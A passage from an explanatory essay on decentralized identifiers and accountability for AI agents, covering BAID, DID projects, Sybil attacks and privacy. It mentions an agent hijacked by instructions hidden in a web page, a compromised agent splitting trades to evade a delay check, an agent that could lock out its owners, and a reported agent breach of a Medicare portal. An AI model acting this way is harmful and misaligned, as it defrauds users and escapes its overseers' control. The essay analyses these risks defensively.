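AgentDID is therefore better at detecting agents that are broken, overloaded or missing part of a conversation than at detecting ones that somebody has turned against their users.

### Proving which program ran: BAID

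In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prove which program ran and who was operating it. They argue that every agent must be tied to a person or organization because AI cannot bear legal responsibility. Their system, BAID, uses verifiable credentials for permissions but records its own kind of identifier on Ethereum instead of a DID. The identifier includes a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its settings and an ID for its user.

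BAID relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The agent's program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that this exact program gave this output. The airline can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing the customer's private data. A thief who steals the agent's key can't use different code to impersonate the agent, because that code can't produce a valid proof.

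Lin and colleagues timed each step on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | What the proof is meant to show | Time to create | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A scan of the operator's face matches the owner's stored template | 15 seconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Settings | The agent's settings match the hash on the blockchain | 31 seconds | 28 milliseconds |
| Each of three turns of work | The registered program ran correctly on data from the stated servers | 38–40 seconds | 43–93 milliseconds |

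Each proof also confirms the one before it, so nobody can drop, repeat or reorder a step unnoticed. The agent being checked does almost all of the computation. At these speeds, a booking that took ten turns would need more than seven minutes of proving. According to the paper's theoretical section, the proofs stay the same size however long the agent works, but in the tests they grew from 238 kilobytes to more than 1,200 after three turns. Registering an agent took almost nine times as much paid computation on Ethereum as in AgentDID, and cost about $7.70 at the prices Xu and colleagues used.

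Under the threat model, the attacker may have stolen the keys and may control the computer the agent runs on. The face check looks weak against such an attacker because the proof shows that two sets of facial measurements match, but not that one of them came from a live camera. Someone who obtained the stored template could presumably submit it as a new scan. The check also limits what an agent can do alone. If agent 42 needs its owner's face before every sensitive step, it can't rebook a canceled flight while the owner sleeps. Saucier considers requiring human approval for every action as much of a failure as storing a key badly.

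BAID also leaves much of the hijacking problem unsolved. In many agents, the program is fairly simple and relies on a language model that runs on another company's servers. BAID can prove that a reply came from OpenAI's server, but not which model wrote it. It can also prove that a web page came from a particular site, but not that the page is safe to read. If agent 42 obeyed instructions hidden in a genuine hotel review, BAID's proof would still be valid, because the registered program had processed an authentic page.

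### Drafts, demonstrations and actual use

Several projects are trying to bring DIDs for agents into practical use. So far, they have mostly produced specifications and demonstrations.

The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that Gaowei Chang started in 2024, has a service that people can use. It identifies agents with a DID method called did:wba. Like did:web, this method keeps DID documents on web servers. A W3C community group favors this approach in a draft, which is not a W3C standard, because it fits the systems companies already run. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call the approach pragmatic but less decentralized than a ledger.

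*AWiki* (Chang, 2026), a slide presentation from April 2026, describes a service that gives an agent a did:wba identifier, a homepage and encrypted messaging. The slides suggest uses such as a hotel's agent ordering toiletries from a supplier's agent. The only real-world case in the slides is an official account and recruitment page for Jinqiu Capital, an investment firm. This is actual use, but it is a much easier test than having an agent spend money.

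A second project started as MCP-I, an identity layer for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, and the foundation later renamed it KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"). According to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, the specification has three levels, and the lowest works with existing login systems instead of DIDs. A company could therefore adopt KYA-OS without adopting DIDs.

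The same announcement mentions early demonstrations in which agents bought things for consumers while the merchant verified the agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission. Version 1.0.0 came out around July. As evidence of interest, Vouched cited nearly 10,000 unique visitors to the project's pages, but that is a poor measure of how many companies run the software. In September, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #65* (2026) listed KYA-OS under "commercial prototyping and practical implementations".

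Other developers are writing new DID methods just for agents. Hommrich (2026), the founder of the German company TrailSign AI, introduced did:trail to W3C's credentials community in March 2026. The project's website, TRAIL Protocol's *Trust Registry for AI Identity Layer*, lists a published specification, working code and a request to add the method to W3C's register. Agents can already create self-signed identifiers that need no registry, but the registry server meant to support identifiers for organizations and their agents was still only planned for the second half of 2026.

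Two rival methods appeared at almost the same time. *did:aip Method Specification* (The Nexus Guard and Johannes, 2026) relies on a registry service for looking up identifiers and replacing keys. *The did:moltrust DID Method Specification* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a method that one Swiss company operates and anchors on a blockchain. Three new methods for the same purpose in about two months support Mozilla's 2021 complaint that there is more incentive to invent a method than to adopt one. All three also depend on a registry for some functions, which fits poorly with the aim of doing without one.

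In August 2026, *MCP Agent DID Framework* (2026) set out how MCP agents could use DIDs to find and authenticate each other. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires in February 2027. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, in groups working on OAuth (a common way to give software limited access to an account), identities for running software, and tracing delegation.

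Companies that deploy agents now have alternatives to DIDs. AGNTCY's *Decentralized Identity*, the documentation for an agent infrastructure project, treats DIDs as one possible kind of identifier and puts more weight on verifiable credentials. Commercial platforms increasingly issue their own agent identifiers in different formats, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). The travel company may need only such an identifier to manage agent 42 internally, but the airline would have to support that platform's format to check the identifier.

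## Who can be held to account when no central registry exists?

Suppose agent 42 books twenty hotel rooms with stolen card details and resells them. The hotel has a valid signature made with the agent's key, but that does little to recover the money or discourage the next fraud. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can create a DID at little or no cost.
2. Blame attached to an identifier deters people only if abandoning the identifier is costly.
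3. A DID alone therefore does not deter fraud.

Decentralized identifiers are cheap and easy to create. A did:key identifier is free, a did:web identifier requires adding one file to a website, and even AgentDID's registration on Ethereum would have cost about $0.88.

### Cheap names

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence or escape blame. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts.

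Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed in 2002 why such attacks are so hard to prevent. An identity made from a public key, much like a did:key identifier, is unforgeable and can last. But nothing about two such identities shows that they belong to different people. Without a trusted authority, a hotel can either test newcomers itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for them. Douceur proved that both approaches have severe limits:

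- **Testing.** The hotel could make each newcomer solve a hard computing puzzle. A fraudster with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as a thousand participants. If the hotel tests newcomers at different times, there is no limit at all, because one computer can solve the puzzles one after another.
- **Vouching.** If the hotel accepts anyone whom five accepted identities vouch for, a fraudster who gets five identities accepted can add as many more as they like.

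The exceptions require all participants to have nearly equal resources and testing to happen simultaneously across the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. He wrote about peer-to-peer networks, but the proofs don't depend on what the identities are for, so they apply to agents too.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that people who can easily get a new pseudonym can misbehave without harming their reputation. Cooperation can still emerge if newcomers accept poor treatment from those with established reputations. For example, a hotel could require an unfamiliar agent to pay in advance and relax the rule after ten honest bookings. Abandoning the DID would mean losing that standing, so an identifier can deter some fraud even if nobody knows who is behind it.

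However, honest newcomers face these burdens too. This is a particular problem for agents because, under Chan and colleagues' rules, a new session is usually a new instance, so each one would start as a newcomer unless it could use the travel company's reputation. A patient fraudster could also make ten honest bookings and then steal on the eleventh.

### Making a fresh start expensive

The usual reply is that credentials make it harder to start over under a new identity. Suppose hotels deal only with agents that hold a credential from a travel licensing authority. After the fraud, the company can create a new DID in seconds, but it also needs a new credential, which the authority can refuse to issue.

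This is a form of identity binding, which Chan and colleagues define as checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A license plate shows other drivers only a number, while the vehicle registry records the car's owner. An agent could also be bound to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes.

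The reply is sound, but it brings back part of what DIDs were meant to remove, because the licensing authority has to recognize a company that applies twice. If several authorities don't compare records, the company can get a new credential from each.

The hotel must also trust the issuers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (now TrustArc), a company that certified websites' privacy practices and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often did no checking. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites with something to hide. The same could happen with credentials for agents, and a valid signature would not help the hotel if the issuer had never checked the agent.

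Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and making them disclose how they work. The European Union already does something similar for electronic signatures. Its eIDAS regulation requires companies that provide officially recognized signature services to be audited at least every two years, and each member state publishes a machine-readable list of those it has approved. A hotel's software could use a list like this to decide which issuers to accept. Such oversight would probably have exposed a certifier that did no checking, but it wouldn't guarantee that every credential is accurate. It would also give governments a say over who can vouch for agents.

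### Tying an agent to its owner

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes one of the more detailed designs for accountability with DIDs. The owner signs a delegation credential that gives the agent limited authority, which others can verify. The credential lists the owner's DID, the agent's DID, a permission, and a start and end time. A program on a blockchain carries out an action only if the ownership record exists, the credential covers the action, the current time is between the start and end times, and the owner hasn't revoked the permission.

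In the paper's worked example, Alice lets an agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes. The agent starts behaving oddly and submits a $50,000 trade. Alice revokes its permission a minute later. The revocation takes about four minutes to become final, which is before the trade's wait is over, so the trade fails.

The delay is a good idea, but in the example it leaves Alice less than nine minutes to react, because revocation takes four minutes. A compromised agent could also avoid the wait by splitting the trade into several smaller ones. Most hotel bookings would fall below the threshold anyway.

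The paper supports its design with proofs and this example, but no experiments. Its theorem on "Sybil and impersonation resistance" proves only that an attacker can't pass as an existing agent without that agent's key. The design relies on blockchain registration fees to deter the mass creation of new agents, and the paper predicts that these fees will make spam "prohibitively expensive". At AgentDID's price, a thousand identities would cost about $880. An attacker could easily cover that by stealing a single block of hotel rooms.

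A more basic problem is that the owner may also be identified only by a DID, as Alice is in the example ("did:ethr:Alice"). A fraudster could create a new owner as easily as a new agent, and the blockchain would then record that one pseudonym is responsible for another. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, saying that if an agent with a pseudonymous owner causes a loss, the system can recover only money that the owner locked up in advance, and anything more is up to the courts. The courts would need the owner's real name, which has to come from someone who verified it.

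### Three ways to find the culprit

DIDs with credentials are one of several ways to connect agent 42 to someone a court can reach. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which builds on systems that most websites already use. It uses OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a website accept a login from a provider such as Google. The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token, a small data file that lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The token refers to two others, one describing the user and one describing the agent. A hotel that trusts the provider can check all three.

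South and colleagues treat verifiable credentials as an alternative or complement to this design. Credentials don't need a central provider, while OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing and canceling tokens. The researchers expect a mixture to be the most practical, such as an ordinary login token containing a credential. Their paper is also a proposal and does not test a working system.

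*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a hierarchy modeled on the one for domain names. A governance authority sets the rules, a single operator runs the worldwide registry, and competing registrars enroll agents. At the two highest levels of assurance, every identity needs its own physical device, such as a security chip or a USB security key. A device can never support a second identity, even after the first is retired, so a fraudster would normally have to buy a new device for each identity at these levels.

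Drake's document is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard. Drake works for 1id.com, a registrar for such identities. According to the May version of the draft, the registrar had enrolled just over 20 test identities.

The three arrangements would treat agent 42's fraud differently:

| | DIDs with credentials | OpenID Connect and OAuth (South and colleagues) | Registry hierarchy (Drake) |
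|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can name the responsible person?** | The credential's issuer, if it checked | The login provider, which may know only an email address | Not the registry; perhaps the registrar or a separate credential issuer |
| **Who can revoke?** | The issuer can cancel the credential; the controller can deactivate the DID if the method allows it | The user or the provider can cancel the agent's access | Nobody can revoke the identity; hotels can refuse the agent |
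| **Who can wrongly exclude an honest agent?** | The issuer, or whoever draws up the list of trusted issuers | The provider, by closing the account | A registrar that refuses to enroll it, or the authority, by rejecting its hardware |
| **What works across organizations?** | Any service that supports the DID method and trusts the issuer | Any service that accepts the provider, usually after a separate sign-in | Any service that accepts the registry's identifiers |

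The registry addresses Douceur's problem most directly because it makes identities scarce, but it is the worst option for identifying who operates an agent. The current draft forbids the registry from including an operator's contact details in an agent's record, although registrars may keep them separately. The May version had an optional field for the operator's email address.

The scarcity is also less useful than it looks. A security key costs tens of dollars, so a single fraud could pay for several. A travel company with 10,000 customers would need 10,000 devices to give every customer's agent an identity at the top levels. It would more likely use keys from its cloud provider, which Drake does not claim are physically scarce.

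For an established travel company, all three arrangements are probably good enough, because the hotel can find the company and take legal action against it. South and colleagues cite a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, despite the airline's argument that it wasn't liable. Nobody needed a special identifier to work out whose chatbot it was. DIDs with credentials have the clearest advantage when the hotel and the company share no login provider but trust the same licensing authority.

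A deliberate fraudster is harder to catch under any of these arrangements. If the login provider knows only a disposable email address, or the issuer never checked a passport, investigators can't trace the fraudster any further.

### Whose sovereignty?

When the subject of a DID is an agent, it is unclear whose control self-sovereign identity is supposed to protect. If agent 42 holds only the key for signing messages and its customer controls the DID document, the customer can replace the key when something goes wrong. If the travel company controls the document, which is more likely, the customer still depends on the company for the identifier, much as people depend on a provider for an email address. If the agent controls its own document, it could replace the keys and lock out both the customer and the company.

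Drake gives the agent the most control. Under the draft, human operators are "accommodated but not required", and moving an identity to a new registrar needs proof from one of the identity's enrolled keys. No administrator can revoke an identity. These rules protect honest agents from a hostile registrar, but they also let dishonest agents keep their identities.

An AI agent can't pay compensation or go to prison, so for accountability it shouldn't have final control over its own identity. The person who answers for the agent should be able to withdraw its authority, regardless of who holds the key used for everyday signing.

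### The case against strong identification

Requiring every agent to carry a permanent identifier tied to a passport would seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong.

If an agent shows the same DID to hotels, airlines and clinics, they can combine their records into a history of the customer's life. With OpenID Connect, the login provider can instead follow an agent from one service to another, according to South and colleagues. In the May version of the draft, Drake deliberately put identifiability ahead of pseudonymity, on the grounds that the reasons for protecting people's anonymity don't apply to machines. But those reasons do apply to the people the machines work for, since an agent's hotel bookings also show where its customer stayed.

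Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Attackers could also use leaked activity logs to identify agents worth hijacking and the websites those agents visit often.

Another drawback is concentration of power. If each hotel chooses the shortest list of issuers to check, this can push users of independent agents toward approved deployers even without a ban.

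Owners could also be falsely accused. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes the owner's signature as "mathematical non-repudiation", meaning that the owner can't later deny the link to the agent. But if a thief signed with the owner's key, an unchangeable record would preserve the false accusation along with the evidence. A court should let the owner show that someone stole the key.

Three measures would reduce some of these costs:

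- **A separate DID for each relationship.** Agent 42 could show one DID to the hotel and another to the airline, so that they couldn't match their records by identifier. They might still match them by the customer's name or payment card. The measure also makes it harder for the hotel to warn the airline about a fraudulent agent, which was one of the main reasons for having agent IDs.
- **Selective disclosure.** The agent could prove that a licensed company runs it without revealing which one. This limits what the hotel learns, but it doesn't help the hotel find the company after a fraud. A few harmless facts in combination may also be enough to identify someone.
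- **Sealed identity records.** A trusted intermediary could hold the customer's name and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify users in criminal investigations. This is the best compromise of the three because the hotel can deal with a pseudonym and a court can still find a person. But hackers could steal the records, and a government could demand them for bad reasons. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the information and under what conditions.

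None of these measures prevents key theft. Separate DIDs with separate keys would limit the damage, since a thief who stole the key the agent uses with the hotel couldn't use it to deceive the airline.

### Agents that don't show an identifier

All of these arrangements assume that the agent presents an identifier. A hotel can require one before it accepts a booking, but an intruder can break into a system without presenting one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

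A DID would have helped the government identify the agent sooner only if the agent had presented it during the breach. A portal can require identification, but this doesn't help if an intruder bypasses the check. For intrusions, ordinary security measures and a duty on AI companies to report incidents quickly would do more than a new kind of identifier.
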